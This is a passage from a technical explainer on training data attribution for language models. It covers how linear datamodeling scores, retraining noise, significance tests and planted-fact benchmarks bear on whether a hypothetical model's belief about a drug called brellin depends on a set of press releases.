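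Ilyas and Engstrom tested a somewhat larger model, the 2-billion-parameter Gemma-2B. When they removed random sets of 1% of its instruction-tuning data, MAGIC had an LDS of 0.97, while TRAK and EK-FAC did no better than guessing. This experiment also used fine-tuning, in which a finished model learns from a small extra dataset. The press releases about brellin are more likely to be in the pretraining data, and nobody can retrain a large model from scratch hundreds of times to measure their effect.

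Li and colleagues also applied LoRIF to models with 7 billion and 70 billion parameters, for which they say computing an LDS was infeasible. They instead used the tail-patch score, which takes less compute. They trained the finished model for one more step on the examples that a method ranked highest for a query, then measured how much the probability of the target answer rose. On the 7-billion-parameter model, the best version of LoRIF scored 0.99% and LoGRA scored 0.55%. On the larger model, they scored 0.39% and 0.18%. These tests covered only fine-tuning data, and the researchers leave validation at the scale of pretraining to future work.

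A tail-patch score measures how a model changes when it is trained on a document again, whereas dependence is how the model would differ if it had never seen the document. A model trained on 40 press releases may learn very little from seeing one of them again, even though it would not hold the belief had it seen none of them.

Other tests for large models don't require retraining. Retrieval benchmarks, which Yu and colleagues contrast with the LDS, check whether a method ranks the supporting documents first. Their test with invented facts is one example. Li and colleagues also had another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, rate how relevant the top-ranked training example was to each of 1,000 queries. It rated 18% of LoRIF's top-ranked examples on the 7-billion-parameter model as completely irrelevant, compared with 32% of LoGRA's. Relevant results help someone who has to read the documents,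 but relevance is weak evidence of influence, as it is with plain text search.

### From a correlation to an error rate

A correlation of 0.464 is hard to interpret by itself. An auditor would rather know how often the method is wrong. We can estimate this roughly from how often the prediction and the outcome fall on the same side of their averages, for example how often a subset predicted to give a higher output than usual actually does.

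Suppose that predictions and outcomes are jointly normal, with an ordinary (Pearson) correlation of r. After rescaling, we can write the prediction as X and the outcome as rX + √(1 − r²)·Z, where X and Z are independent standard normal variables. If we plot X against Z, the points are spread evenly in all directions around the centre. The prediction and the outcome have the same sign in two opposite wedges, each with an angle of π/2 + arcsin(r). Dividing the two wedges by the full circle, 2π, gives

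probability of agreement = 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

The LDS is a Spearman correlation, so we first convert it to a Pearson correlation, r. For jointly normal variables, r = 2 sin(π × LDS / 6). An LDS of 0.464 therefore corresponds to an r of about 0.48 and to agreement about 66% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The same calculation gives 59% agreement for an LDS of 0.257 and 94% for MAGIC's LDS of 0.983.

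Strong predictions are more reliable than weak ones. With r at 0.48, a prediction one standard deviation above average is right about the direction 71% of the time, and one two standard deviations above average is right 86% of the time. An auditor who acted only on strong predictions would be right more often than the overall rate of 66%, but would have to ignore most predictions.

These percentages are approximate. Vary and colleagues found that the normal assumption worked well for converting between the two kinds of correlation, with average errors below 0.006 across 220 settings. But the outputs on WikiText-2 departed from a normal distribution, more clearly so when averaged over more seeds. The 0.464 also comes from outputs averaged over only five seeds, so some of the disagreement is retraining noise that no attribution method could predict.

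### Random halves are not chosen sources

The 66% applies to random halves of the training data. An auditor wants to know what would happen if only one chosen source were missing, and a high LDS is little evidence that a method can predict this.

Suppose again that there are 40 press releases. A random half of the training data will contain about 20 of them, and the chance that it contains none is less than one in a trillion. If any handful of releases is enough to teach the model that brellin is safe, practically every retrained model will have learned it from them. Other documents will still make the outputs vary from subset to subset. A method could predict all of that variation and be completely wrong about what a model trained without the releases would output.

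Adding up scores makes this worse. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) points out that quite different relationships between the training subset and the outputs can produce the same set of individual scores, and therefore the same sums. *GRASP* (2026) tries to avoid this by scoring whole subsets and including a term to account for documents that duplicate each other.

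Accuracy also depends on how much data is removed. Ilyas and Engstrom found that MAGIC was almost perfect when they removed a random 1% of the data and less accurate when they removed 20%. MAGIC extrapolates linearly from the full training set, so its predictions become less accurate as more data is removed. The press releases are far less than 1% of the data, which is encouraging, but unlike a random sample, they are all about the same thing.

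Some experiments do remove chosen data. Li and colleagues used the attribution method LoRIF to rank all 232,585 passages in a larger training set by their influence on a query, then removed the highest-ranked ones and retrained GPT-2 small. They measured the model's perplexity on the query, which is higher when the model predicts the text less well. Removing the top 128 passages raised perplexity by 0.87 on average, and removing the top 1% raised it by 2.87. Models with less data also trained for fewer steps, which could explain part of the rise. But when they removed the lowest-ranked 1% instead, which shortened training by the same amount, perplexity fell by 0.68. LoRIF clearly separated helpful passages from harmful ones, though the experiment covered only ten queries, with three seeds for each removal.

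Quirke and colleagues ran a similar experiment with MAGIC on a 7-billion-parameter model. They fine-tuned the model on text about biology and used MAGIC to score how much each token (a word or part of a word) contributed to the model's answers on a biosecurity test. When they retrained the model without the highest-scoring 10% of tokens, its loss on the test rose by 0.062, compared with 0.003 when they removed a random 10%.

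These experiments are closer to the auditor's problem than an LDS is, and their results are encouraging. Removing the documents a method identifies as influential has a larger effect than removing others. But the experiments don't measure how often the method would identify the press releases as influential when the model had learned its answer elsewhere, because the researchers used the method to choose which documents to remove and didn't start with documents they already suspected.

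### An average over queries says little about one belief

Vary and colleagues' 0.464 is an average over 481 documents. The method could have scored 0.464 on every document, or 0.80 on half of them and 0.128 on the rest. By the conversion above, the second case would mean agreement about 80% of the time for one half and 54% for the other. An auditor who knows only the average can't tell which half the question about brellin is in.

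Quirke and colleagues report an average LDS of 0.257 ± 0.015 for EK-FAC over 50 queries. That confidence interval is only for the average, and the score for a single query could be much further from 0.257.

In principle, the auditor could compute an LDS for the brellin question alone. This takes no extra training if somebody has already retrained the auditor's model on enough subsets, because the retrained models can answer any question. But the result would be less precise than an average over many queries. With 100 subsets, the standard error for a single query would be around 0.08, so a true score of 0.46 could easily be measured as 0.35 or 0.55.

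### A method can misjudge the size of an effect

The LDS uses only ranks, so multiplying all of a method's predictions by 1,000 doesn't change it. This matters in practice because when Ilyas and Engstrom plotted predictions against the true losses, TRAK's and EK-FAC's had the wrong order of magnitude. The researchers had to rescale them to fit them on the same graph as MAGIC's.

*Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* explains how this happens with TRAK. Let n be the number of training examples and B the length of the vector of true parameters, which is large in a large model. Under the paper's assumptions, an example's influence on a prediction about itself is roughly proportional to B²/n, while its influence on an unrelated prediction is at most around B/n. The influences that matter are therefore about B times larger than the rest.

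TRAK's first shortcut, treating the network as linear, introduces an error of up to about B²/n in the first case and B/n in the second, which can be as large as the influence itself. The large influences still stay large and the small ones stay small. The formula for dropping one example adds very little error. The random projection is more harmful. Compressing gradients from d numbers to k multiplies the large influences by about k/d but the small ones by only about √(k/d). Keeping one number in 100, for example, would make the large influences about 100 times smaller and the small ones only 10 times smaller. With too much compression, the two groups overlap.

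The paper also simulates this with a 200-parameter model. The table gives the range that contains the middle 90% of examples' influences on themselves. The last column divides the bottom of that range by the 95th percentile for unrelated examples, so a number below 1 means the two groups overlap.

| Stage | Influence of examples on themselves | Separation from unrelated examples |
|---|---|---|
| True influence | 0.11 to 0.61 | 1.66 |
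| After treating the network as linear | 0.18 to 1.09 | 1.49 |
| TRAK, keeping half the dimensions | 0.08 to 0.48 | 1.11 |
| TRAK, keeping a quarter | 0.04 to 0.24 | 0.89 |
| TRAK, keeping a tenth | 0.01 to 0.11 | 0.42 |

Depending on the settings, the estimates can be more than 50% larger than the true influences or several times too small. The order of individual examples also changes, so TRAK may not rank documents correctly even when it compresses little enough to keep the two groups apart. The main proofs cover only models with fewer parameters than training examples, but the paper reports similar behaviour in an experiment on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images.

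### A change in log-odds need not change the verdict

A correct estimate of a source's effect isn't enough to show whether a belief depends on that source, because the answer also depends on the initial log-odds of the belief. For example, say that removing the press releases lowers the log-odds of "safe" by 1. If the log-odds were 4, they fall to 3, and the probability of "safe" falls only from 0.98 to 0.95. The model still holds the belief, so the belief doesn't depend on the releases. If the log-odds were 0.5, they fall to −0.5, and the probability falls from 0.62 to 0.38, which makes "safe" less likely than not.

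The auditor needs to know whether the effect is larger than the margin, which is the distance between the model's log-odds and zero. The auditor can easily measure the margin by asking the model about brellin, but has to use the attribution method to estimate the effect, whose size matters as much as its direction.

The LDS doesn't test whether retraining changes a model's answer. In their image and text classification experiments, Vary and colleagues measured the margin, and the score depended only on how well the method ranked the retrained models by margin. For GPT-2, they measured the loss on whole documents, where there is no answer to change.

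A method that ranks every subset perfectly but estimates every effect at half its true size would have an LDS of 1. If the model's log-odds for "safe" are 4 and removing the press releases would lower them by 5, the method would predict a fall of only 2.5. An auditor relying on it would expect a model trained without the releases to still call brellin safe with a probability of 82%, when the true probability would be 27%.

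## How much of a measured influence is retraining noise?

Suppose the auditor retrains the model without the press releases to test whether its belief about brellin depends on them. The new model's answer would not settle the question, because another run on the same documents would produce a different model, which might give a different answer. The retraining results that researchers treat as the ground truth for attribution are therefore partly random.

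### Why two runs on the same data differ

Training from scratch starts from random parameters. The training program then shuffles the data into batches, and each batch changes the parameters, which alters the effect of every later batch. Many programs also use dropout, which switches off random parts of the network at each step. Many parameter settings fit the data about equally well, so these random choices affect which one the network ends up near.

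In an invented example, the auditor trains ten models, two for each of five retraining seeds. The table gives the log-odds of the answer "safe", so a positive number means the model is more likely than not to answer that brellin is safe.

| Seed | With the releases | Without the releases | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 0.9 | 1.8 |
| 2 | 1.9 | −0.4 | 2.3 |
| 3 | 3.4 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| 4 | 2.2 | 0.3 | 1.9 |
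| 5 | 2.8 | 1.1 | 1.7 |
| Average | 2.6 | 0.7 | 1.9 |

If the auditor compares runs with the same seed, the measured effect of the releases is always between 1.7 and 2.3. If the seeds differ, it can range from 0.3 (seed 2 with the releases, seed 3 without) to 3.8 (seed 3 with, seed 2 without). This is why Li and colleagues paired their runs by seed when they tested LoRIF. Pairing doesn't always help this much, because in some training procedures a small change in the data makes two runs with the same seed diverge widely.

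Four of the five models trained without the releases still call brellin safe. Another model trained without them would probably hold the same belief, so the belief doesn't depend on the releases. An auditor who retrained only with seed 2 would wrongly conclude that it does.

Ilyas and Engstrom divide the error of any prediction about a retrained model into two parts:

average squared error = (prediction − average output)² + variance of the output across seeds

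A better attribution method can reduce the first part, but no method that uses only the training data can reduce the second. In the example, the outputs without the releases have a standard deviation of about 0.8 across seeds. Even a correct prediction of the average, 0.7, would typically miss the result of a single run by about 0.8.

### Early evidence from single images

Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*, measured how often this noise hides the effect of one training example. They used 150 images of three handwritten digits (which they call MNIST3) and 500 small photographs from CIFAR-10. For each training image, they trained a small image classifier ten times with the image and ten times without it, and kept the last five checkpoints of each run. They then compared the losses of the 50 models trained with the image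 and the 50 trained without it on every test image.

They then used a t-test to check whether the average difference in loss was distinguishable from zero. A high p-value means that noise alone could easily have produced the difference. The table gives the mean p-value over all pairs of a training image and a test image.

| Dataset | Initial parameters vary | Only the batches vary |
|---|---|---|
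| MNIST3 | 0.331 | 0.025 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.692 | 0.487 |

At the usual threshold of p < 0.05, the effect of a typical image could not be distinguished from noise when the initial parameters varied. Larger models were noisier. On MNIST3 with only the batches varying, the mean p-value rose from 0.025 for a two-layer network to 0.370 for a three-layer one and 0.786 for a vision transformer.

The p-values are a rough guide to which settings were noisier, not exact probabilities. If removing an image never had any effect, a well-calibrated test would give p-values that average 0.5, and 0.692 is higher than that. One likely reason is that the runs with and without an image shared their initial parameters, but the test estimated the noise by comparing every run with every other, so it counted as noise the differences between seeds that cancel out of the average. The test also treated 2,500 comparisons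 among 100 models as independent, which lowers the p-values.

Nguyen and colleagues concluded that people should trust attributions only for pairs of examples with low noise, which were rare but turned up in most of their experiments, and that attribution cannot be used at all where there are no such pairs. They also warn against methods whose scores vary less than the true effects. One method, which compares only the directions of two gradients, had a mean p-value of 0.003 on MNIST3 when the initial parameters varied, while the true effects had a mean p-value of 0.331. An auditor who ran this method several times would get consistent scores and might wrongly conclude that they were accurate.

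In Nguyen and colleagues' main MNIST3 experiment, the average scores from the attribution methods did not correlate with the average true effects. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, think results like this are weak evidence against the methods. Removing one example from a large dataset hardly changes the range of models that training can produce, so detecting the change takes many runs. They call leave-one-out retraining "not broken, just noisy", and in their own test, common methods approximated its results well. Nguyen and colleagues used only ten runs per image, so noise could explain their result, but that doesn't show that the methods were accurate.

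Brellin is an easier case in one respect. The auditor wants to remove all 40 press releases at once, and because they make the same claim, removing them should have a larger effect than removing one photograph among 500.

### How noise lowers a measured correlation

When researchers compute a linear datamodeling score, they also compare predictions with noisy retraining results, so even a perfect method would score below 1. Vary and colleagues work out by how much. They start by writing the output of one run as

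f(S, seed) = F(S) + ε

where F(S) is the average output over all possible seeds for training subset S, and ε is the amount by which this run differs from it. The deviations average zero for each subset.

Suppose researchers train R models on each subset and average their outputs. If the runs are independent, averaging divides the variance of the noise by R, so the variance of the averaged outputs across subsets is

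σ_F² + σ_ε²/R

where σ_F² is the variance of F(S) across subsets (the signal) and σ_ε² is the variance across seeds (the noise). The noise is unrelated to the attribution method's predictions g(S), so it doesn't change the covariance between predictions and outputs. A correlation is a covariance divided by two standard deviations, which gives

measured correlation = Cov(g, F) / (σ_g × √(σ_F² + σ_ε²/R)) = true correlation / √(1 + λ/R)

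Here λ = σ_ε²/σ_F² is the noise-to-signal ratio. The formula applies to Pearson correlations, but the LDS, a rank correlation, shrinks in much the same way. Statisticians call this shrinkage attenuation, and the psychologist Charles Spearman described it in 1904.

Vary and colleagues estimated λ for an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, the language model BERT fine-tuned on the question-answering dataset QNLI, and GPT-2 small fine-tuned on WikiText-2. The table gives the median λ over queries. The other columns follow from the formula.

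| Dataset | Median λ | Share of single-run variance that is noise | A true 0.50 measured with one seed | With five seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3.43 | 77% | 0.24 | 0.39 |
| QNLI | 0.19 | 16% | 0.46 | 0.49 |
| WikiText-2 | 0.39 | 28% | 0.42 | 0.48 |

For CIFAR-10 with five seeds, √(1 + 3.43/5) is about 1.30, so a correlation of 0.50 is measured as 0.50/1.30, or about 0.39. With one seed, the divisor is √4.43, or about 2.10, and the measured correlation falls to 0.24. A researcher could easily blame the attribution method for this drop, which comes entirely from retraining noise in the test.

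The classifier probably has the highest ratio because it started from random parameters, while BERT and GPT-2 started from fixed pretrained ones and so could diverge less. If the press releases about brellin were in the pretraining data, the auditor would have to repeat pretraining to remove them, and the low ratios for the two language models include none of the noise from that stage.

The ratio also depends on how much data the researchers remove. Vary and colleagues removed a random half. A calculation in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* implies that, if the effects of documents are additive, the variance of the signal is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the share removed. The variance is therefore about 25 times smaller when p is 1% than when p is 50%. If the noise stayed the same, the ratio for WikiText-2 would rise from 0.39 to about 10, and a true correlation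 of 0.50 would be measured as 0.29 with five seeds.

On random halves of WikiText-2, though, noise explains little of the methods' failure. With the median λ, removing the noise would raise EK-FAC's five-seed LDS from 0.464 to only about 0.48, and its accuracy on the direction of a change from the 66% calculated earlier to 67%. Nearly all the remaining error comes from the attributions.

### How to correct for the noise

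The obvious remedy is to train more models on each subset, but this leaves less computing for new subsets. Vary and colleagues instead estimate the noise and subtract it:

1. Train at least two models, with different seeds, on each subset.
2. Calculate the variance between models trained on the same subset, and average it over the subsets. This estimates σ_ε².
3. Average the outputs for each subset and calculate the variance of these averages across subsets. Subtract σ_ε²/R to estimate σ_F².
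4. Divide the covariance between predictions and averaged outputs by σ_g × σ_F.

For example, suppose two seeds per subset give a measured correlation of 0.303. The averaged outputs have a variance of 2.715, and the outputs of models trained on the same subset have a variance of 3.43. Averaging two seeds halves the latter to 1.715, so the signal's variance is 2.715 − 1.715, or 1. The corrected correlation is 0.303 × √2.715, or 0.50.

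The guaranteed error shrinks with the cube root of the number of training runs under plain averaging with the best choice of R, and with the square root under the correction. Halving the error therefore takes about eight times as many runs without the correction and four times as many with it. On CIFAR-10, applying the correction with two seeds removed much of the bias that remained after averaging 20 seeds without it.

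The correction becomes unstable when nearly all the measured variance is noise, because it then divides by a small and uncertain number. Vary and colleagues therefore don't let the corrected variance fall below a quarter of the measured variance, so the correction can at most double a correlation, which is too little if λ/R is above 3.

Attribution scores are noisy too, because they depend on which trained model the researcher analyses. Averaging the scores from E models helps, and the approximate formula is the same as for averaging retrained outputs, with E in place of R and the attribution method's own noise-to-signal ratio in place of λ. An auditor of a commercial model usually can't do this because they have only one trained model to analyse.

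Checking one belief can also involve noise that doesn't affect the grading of a method. For WikiText-2, Vary and colleagues used the same seeds for every subset. If a seed raises the output on all subsets equally, the correlation doesn't change, so they removed such shifts before estimating the noise. But an auditor who compares the existing model with one retrained from a different seed can't remove these shifts. In the brellin table, they are the main reason comparisons between different seeds range from 0.3 to 3.8.

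### The average model and the model in use

The correction estimates how well a method predicts F(S), the average output over all seeds, but people use a single model from one training run.

Suppose a method predicts F(S) perfectly. Its true correlation is 1, so its correlation with single-run outputs is 1/√(1 + λ), which is about 0.48 for CIFAR-10, 0.92 for QNLI and 0.85 for WikiText-2. By the same conversion as before, even this perfect predictor of the average would be right about the direction of a change in a single run only 66%, 87% and 82% of the time, respectively.

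*Data Shapley in One Training Run* makes a related criticism of methods based on repeated retraining. These methods give training data the same scores for every model a training procedure could produce, so they can't explain what is specific to one model. The paper's alternative calculates scores for a particular model during its training run.

Which model matters depends on what the auditor wants to know. Suppose the company released the model from seed 2. That model calls brellin safe, but it would not have if it had been trained with the same seed and without the press releases. If the auditor wants to explain why this model gives this answer, the press releases are a good explanation.

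The average matters more to a reader deciding whether to believe the answer, because the seed has nothing to do with whether brellin is safe. The other four seeds show that the rest of the training data is usually enough to produce the belief, even if the released model came from the one seed where it wasn't. They don't show whether that data is reliable. The average also matters to a developer who plans to retrain without the releases, unless the new run will use the old seed.

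### Does fixing the seed remove the limit?

Ilyas and Engstrom fix the seed when they use MAGIC, so runs on the same data don't vary, and a perfect method could reach a correlation of 1 with single runs.

MAGIC comes close in some settings. When Ilyas and Engstrom removed a random 1% of CIFAR-10, its LDS was 0.96, while existing methods reached about 0.25. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* repeated this kind of test with ten seeds, holding one fixed each time. On CIFAR-10, the average LDS was 0.909 with 1% of the data removed and 0.778 with 5% removed. For a language model with 92 million parameters, fine-tuned on short stories, it was above 0.99 at both percentages. Because the seed was fixed in each test, seed noise can't explain the lower scores on CIFAR-10. The likely cause is MAGIC's linear extrapolation.

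MAGIC's lead over other methods may come partly from the choice of test. Ilyas and Engstrom note that earlier methods predict how a new model would behave on average. A test that fixes the seed measures how well they predict the outcome of one run, which even a perfect prediction of the average might get wrong.

MAGIC therefore avoids the limit by predicting the result of retraining with one particular seed. With seed 2, a perfect version would correctly predict that removing the press releases gives log-odds of −0.4. The auditor would learn nothing from this about the other seeds, where the model still calls brellin safe.

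Some training procedures remain unpredictable even with a fixed seed. Ilyas and Engstrom say that the usual additive attribution methods can't work well for procedures that don't respond smoothly to small changes in the data. They often avoided this problem by starting their analysis after a few hundred training steps, but then MAGIC can't account for the data used in those steps.

*Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* tries to share MAGIC's backward passes between queries, but this makes the attributions much less accurate. With 50 backward passes for 500 CIFAR-10 images, its best method had an LDS of 0.34, compared with 0.91 for a separate pass per image. An auditor checking only one belief doesn't need to share passes.

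### Influence as a change in the range of outcomes

Mlodozeniec and colleagues look at the whole distribution of outputs over seeds instead of choosing between one run and the average. They define an example's influence as the difference between the distributions with and without it. This difference can be measured by the change in the mean, the change in the variance, or the Wasserstein distance, which is how far probability must be moved to turn one distribution into the other. The LDS is the special case that uses only the mean.

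These measures can disagree. In a small regression problem, the researchers found that removing one example moved the average prediction the most. Removing another moved the average only modestly but made the predictions vary much more from run to run, and this example was more influential by Wasserstein distance.

The mean alone can also mislead the auditor. Suppose the log-odds of "safe" without the press releases average 1 and are normally distributed across seeds. If their standard deviation is 0.5, about 98% of models would still answer that brellin is safe. If it is 3, only 63% would. The average effect of the releases is the same in both cases, but in the second the auditor should be much less confident about how a new model would answer.

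Mlodozeniec and colleagues also propose a way to estimate the distribution without retraining on the reduced data. They train several models on the full data and use influence functions to shift each model's parameters, which gives approximate samples of the models that training without the example would produce. This fits the definition of dependence well, because the auditor could count how many of the shifted models still call brellin safe.

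One proof partly answers the objection that influence functions assume a single best setting of the parameters. It shows that if training settles at one of many possible minima, with step sizes that shrink suitably, the exact effect of changing an example's weight approaches the influence-function formula. The result excludes parameter changes in directions where the loss is flat, which had little effect on the measured outputs. In a regression experiment on the strength of concrete, the correlation between the exact effect and the formula's estimate rose to about 90% late in training.

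These experiments are small and use handwritten digits and data about concrete. Developers often stop training language models well before the loss reaches a minimum. The method also needs several models trained on the full data, but a company that trained its model once has only one sample from the distribution.

### Influence as a statistical test

*F-INE* (Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of two harmful documents. Removing one always raises a model's accuracy by 0.1 percentage points, while removing the other raises it by 1 point, but only in one run out of ten. The average gain is the same, so it doesn't show which document is more influential. A developer who will retrain once should probably remove the document with the reliable effect. A developer who will train many models and keep the best should remove the other, since ten runs have a 65% chance of showing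 the larger gain at least once.

Their answer is to define influence by how easily someone could tell, from a model's output, whether its training data included the documents. Call the distribution of outputs with the documents P and the distribution without them Q. Someone who sees one output and guesses which distribution it came from can make two errors:

- a type I error, with probability α, is to say that the documents were missing when they were there
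- a type II error, with probability β, is to say that they were there when they were missing

A stricter rule for saying "missing" lowers α but raises β. Each α has a lowest possible β, and the curve of these values is the documents' f-influence. If the documents have no effect, P and Q are identical and the lowest possible β is 1 − α, which is no better than guessing. The further the curve lies below the line β = 1 − α, the greater the influence.

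Two such curves can cross, so they don't always show which documents have more influence. Panda and colleagues argue that this problem disappears for models trained in many similar steps. By a result like the central limit theorem, the curve approaches the one for two normal distributions with the same spread, whose means differ by μ standard deviations. A single number then describes it:

μ = Φ⁻¹(1 − α) − Φ⁻¹(β)

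where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. If μ is 1, someone who accepts a 5% chance of a type I error will make a type II error 74% of the time. If μ is 3, this falls to 9%.

In the brellin table, the releases change the average log-odds by 1.9, and the standard deviation across seeds is about 0.7, so μ is roughly 2.8 in size. That is a strong influence, but four of the five models trained without the releases still call brellin safe, so the belief doesn't depend on them. Detecting an effect therefore doesn't show that it was large enough to change the answer.

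Measuring μ directly would take hundreds of training runs. Panda and colleagues' algorithm, f-INE, avoids this by collecting measurements throughout one run. After each pass through the data, it compares the gradient for the question with the gradients for two batches, one with the documents and one without. It also trains a second model and subtracts that model's measurements from the first's to remove trends the two share.

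This takes much less compute, but the measurements fit the definition less closely. The model learns from the press releases throughout the run, so the measurements "without" them still come from a model that has seen them. The measurements also come from different moments of one run rather than from separate runs. f-INE tries every threshold for telling the two sets of measurements apart and keeps the largest μ it finds, so noise alone will tend to produce a nonzero score.

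When the researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B with three seeds, f-INE's scores varied 64% less between runs, relative to their size, than those of LESS, a version of TracIn for language models. But stable scores can still be wrong, as Nguyen and colleagues warned. A separate test of whether f-INE finds documents planted to change a model's opinions is better evidence for the method.

### Which approach suits a decision to discount?

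Nguyen and colleagues would restrict attribution to cases with little noise, which keeps the auditor from acting on an effect caused by the random seed. But checking whether a case has little noise requires retraining the model repeatedly, and an auditor who has done that for the press releases already knows their effect and no longer needs an attribution.

Vary and colleagues' averaging and correction suit researchers who compare methods over many queries, because they prevent a good method from being rejected over a noisy test. They give the auditor a fairer estimate of a method's general accuracy, but don't show how noisy the model's answer about brellin is.

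A significance test, like Panda and colleagues', seems closest to what an auditor needs because it checks whether one source had a real effect. But with enough runs, the test will detect an effect far too small to change any answer. It may also miss an effect that changes the answer completely if there are few runs, so a nonsignificant result is weak evidence that the belief is independent of the releases.

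The useful number for deciding whether to discount the belief is the share of models trained without the releases that would still call brellin safe. The distributional approach estimates this share most directly, though nobody has shown that it works for large language models. Five runs are too few to measure the share precisely, and a check needs more runs the closer the share is to a half.

Effects too small to detect through the noise matter less than they seem to. Suppose that removing the releases lowers the average log-odds by only 0.2, when the standard deviation across seeds is 0.7. This can move the average from "safe" to "not safe" only if the average started below 0.2. Then, if the outputs are roughly normal, at least 39% of models trained *with* the releases would already say that brellin isn't safe. The released model's answer, whichever it was, would depend more on the seed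 than on the press releases.

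## How often do attributions blame the wrong data or miss the right data?

An auditor who relies on attribution can blame the press releases for a belief that doesn't depend on them (a *false positive*) or miss a real dependence (a *false negative*). A linear datamodeling score doesn't show how common either mistake is. To count these mistakes, researchers need cases where they already know which documents are responsible, and they usually create such cases by planting the documents in the training data.

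### Invented facts with known sources

Yu and colleagues' Controlled Attribution Benchmark uses invented facts. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B, a language model with 4 billion parameters, on documents about 50 made-up functions. Each function returns a fixed, made-up value, whatever number goes in. The documents came in seven styles, such as tutorials and cheat sheets, with 1 to 50 documents per function. They then asked the model for each function's output, using a phrasing that none of these documents contained, and ranked all the training documents by their estimated influence on the answer.

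They measured recall. If 50 documents state a fact, recall is the share of those 50 that the method ranks in its top 50. A random ranking would score 2%.

A harder version added one lookalike for every document. Each lookalike is a single line that copies the question's wording and ends in the right value, but is about a different function.

| Documents per fact | TRAK | EK-FAC | TRAK, with lookalikes | EK-FAC, with lookalikes | BM25, with lookalikes |
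|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 70% | 1% | 7% | 100% |
| 5 | 53% | 74% | 0% | 2% | 99% |
| 10 | 24% | 67% | 0% | 1% | 99% |
| 30 | 8% | 37% | 0% | 3% | 95% |
| 50 | 7% | 45% | 0% | 18% | 89% |

Without lookalikes, BM25, a plain text search, had perfect recall throughout, while TracIn, SOURCE and TrackStar averaged between 14% and 23%. It did so well because every function has a unique name, which appears in the question and in the right documents but never in the lookalikes. A search for "brellin" lacks this advantage because it also finds the toxicology papers.

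Each fact had 50 right documents, and EK-FAC's top 50 held about 22 of them, along with 28 wrong ones. It therefore missed 55% of the right documents, and 55% of the documents it flagged were wrong. It flagged only 1.1% of the 2,450 wrong documents, so a right document was about 40 times as likely to be flagged as a wrong one (45% against 1.1%). This is EK-FAC's *likelihood ratio*; TRAK's was about 4. More than half of EK-FAC's flags were still wrong because wrong documents outnumbered right ones by 49 to 1.

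Repeating facts across documents may not explain the whole decline, because every model trained for about 1,000 steps and so saw each document 200 times when there was one per fact, but only four times when there were 50. Compressing the gradients also contributed to TRAK's decline. When the researchers kept about 30 times as many dimensions of each gradient, its recall fell from 97% to 51% instead of from 88% to 7%.

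Yu and colleagues conclude that the number of facts matters less than repetition or lookalikes, and this holds for most methods. But with ten documents per fact, EK-FAC's recall fell from 67% to 22% when they raised the number of facts from 50 to 100, and a commercial model's training data contain far more facts than that.

### Why repetition hides a source

If any one of 50 documents is enough to teach a model a fact, a method that correctly estimates the effect of removing each one alone will give every document a score of zero. But removing all 50 would remove the belief.

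The same thing happens more gradually when each document affects the model a little less than the one before. In an invented example, the log-odds of "brellin is safe" are −2 without any press releases, and each release closes a fifth of the remaining gap to 3.

| Press releases | Log-odds with all of them | Effect of removing one | Sum of the single effects | Effect of removing all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
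| 5 | 1.36 | 0.41 | 2.05 | 3.36 |
| 10 | 2.46 | 0.13 | 1.34 | 4.46 |
| 20 | 2.94 | 0.014 | 0.29 | 4.94 |
| 40 | 3.00 | 0.0002 | 0.007 | 5.00 |

In every row, a model trained without the releases would have negative log-odds that brellin is safe, so the belief depends on them. With five releases, an auditor who adds up the single effects gets this right, because 1.36 minus 2.05 is negative. With ten, the auditor predicts log-odds of 1.12 and wrongly concludes that the belief doesn't depend on the releases. With 40, the predicted effect is almost zero, although the real effect is at its largest. Each release appears to matter less as the publicity campaign teaches the model its claim more thoroughly.

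The linear datamodeling score can't reveal this error, because a random half of the training data practically never leaves out the whole source.

Repetition lowers the scores of all 50 documents together, so they could still rank above the rest. In the benchmark they often didn't, and repetition alone doesn't explain why.

### A few words carry the evidence

The usual methods score a document by averaging over all its tokens, but only a few tokens state the fact. Yu and colleagues scored each token separately and found that averaging obscured the scores of the tokens that mattered.

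The loss function makes this worse. Language models train on cross-entropy, which is −ln(p) for a token that the model predicted with probability p. The researchers compare it with the negative log-odds, −ln(p / (1 − p)), and show that

gradient of cross-entropy = (1 − p) × gradient of negative log-odds

When a model has learned a fact well, it predicts the word that states the fact with near certainty. At a probability of 0.99, that word's loss gradient is only a hundredth of its log-odds gradient, while for a harder word, at a probability of 0.2, the fraction is four fifths. The attribution score then mostly reflects words that have nothing to do with the fact. In one case, the highest-scoring tokens were the names of items in a list, and a document that stated the right answer ranked 1,499th out of 1,500. It ranked 12th when the score used negative log-odds instead.

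The researchers propose using the gradient of the negative log-odds and averaging only the ten highest-scoring tokens in each document. In a test with lookalikes and 50 documents per fact, the gradient dot product had a recall of 1% with neither change, 30% with only the top ten tokens, 35% with only the negative log-odds, and 100% with both. Across six methods and all their settings, the two changes together raised recall by 35 to 72 percentage points.

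TrackStar still found only 13% of the right documents when there were lookalikes. In a second task, the model learned rules for sending objects to one of two queues. For example, a suitcase goes to one queue if it has a red strap and to the other if it doesn't. Even the best gradient-based method on this task, EK-FAC with the two changes, found an average of only 55% of the right documents, up from 19% without them. An auditor would also have to decide how many tokens to keep without knowing the right answer, a difficulty the researchers acknowledge.

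Averaging scores over tokens favoured the lookalikes, which were about 12 tokens long, compared with roughly 250 for a real document. When the researchers used the new loss and summed the token scores instead of averaging them, EK-FAC's recall with lookalikes rose from 18% to 99%. TRAK also multiplies each document's score by one minus the average probability of its tokens. This factor was about 0.2 for the lookalikes and below 0.01 for the real documents, which the model had memorised, so TRAK ranked a lookalike first for every question.

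Models trained without any lookalikes answered every question correctly once they had five documents per fact, so the answers didn't depend on the lookalikes. The lookalikes may still have influenced the answers, since they use the question's wording and end in the right value.

### Stating a fact is not the same as causing a belief

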